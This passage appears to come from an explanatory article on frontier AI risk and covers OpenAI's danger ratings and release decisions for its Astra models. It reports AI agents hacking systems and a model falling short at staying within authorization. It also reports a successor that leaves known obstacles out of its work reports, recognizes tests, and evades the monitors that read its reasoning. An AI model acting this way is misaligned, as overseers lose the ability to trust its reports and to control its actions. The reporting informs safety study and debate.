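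Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the problem is probably "as simple as engineering", according to Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. Engineering would have prevented the incidents that began with a misconfigured test, but it would not by itself give the agents better goals. Containment also can't protect a world that has deliberately put AI in charge of its power grids. The worrying part for the optimists' case is that developers ran these models in large numbers before understanding how they would behave.

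### Developers' ratings and release decisions

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models' abilities could be, and has given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating, "Critical", for hacking. The rating concerns ability, so an aligned model could receive it too. OpenAI says a model this capable needs safeguards against both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model itself. In August 2026, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements, and began using monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can interrupt dangerous activity.

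OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later, and had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. A developer can therefore notice that a new model falls short and decline to release it, even when commercial competition is fierce.

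It is less clear how much safer the replacement is. According to OpenAI's assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models learn to recognize them, so similar scores may mean that alignment is getting worse. OpenAI had said that the evidence of evasion by GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade.

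GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI. If models like this do more of the work of developing their successors, an omission in one model's reports could hide a flaw in the next model. Customers also have more reason to depend on GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI offers it for law, finance and scientific research at 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's prices (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).
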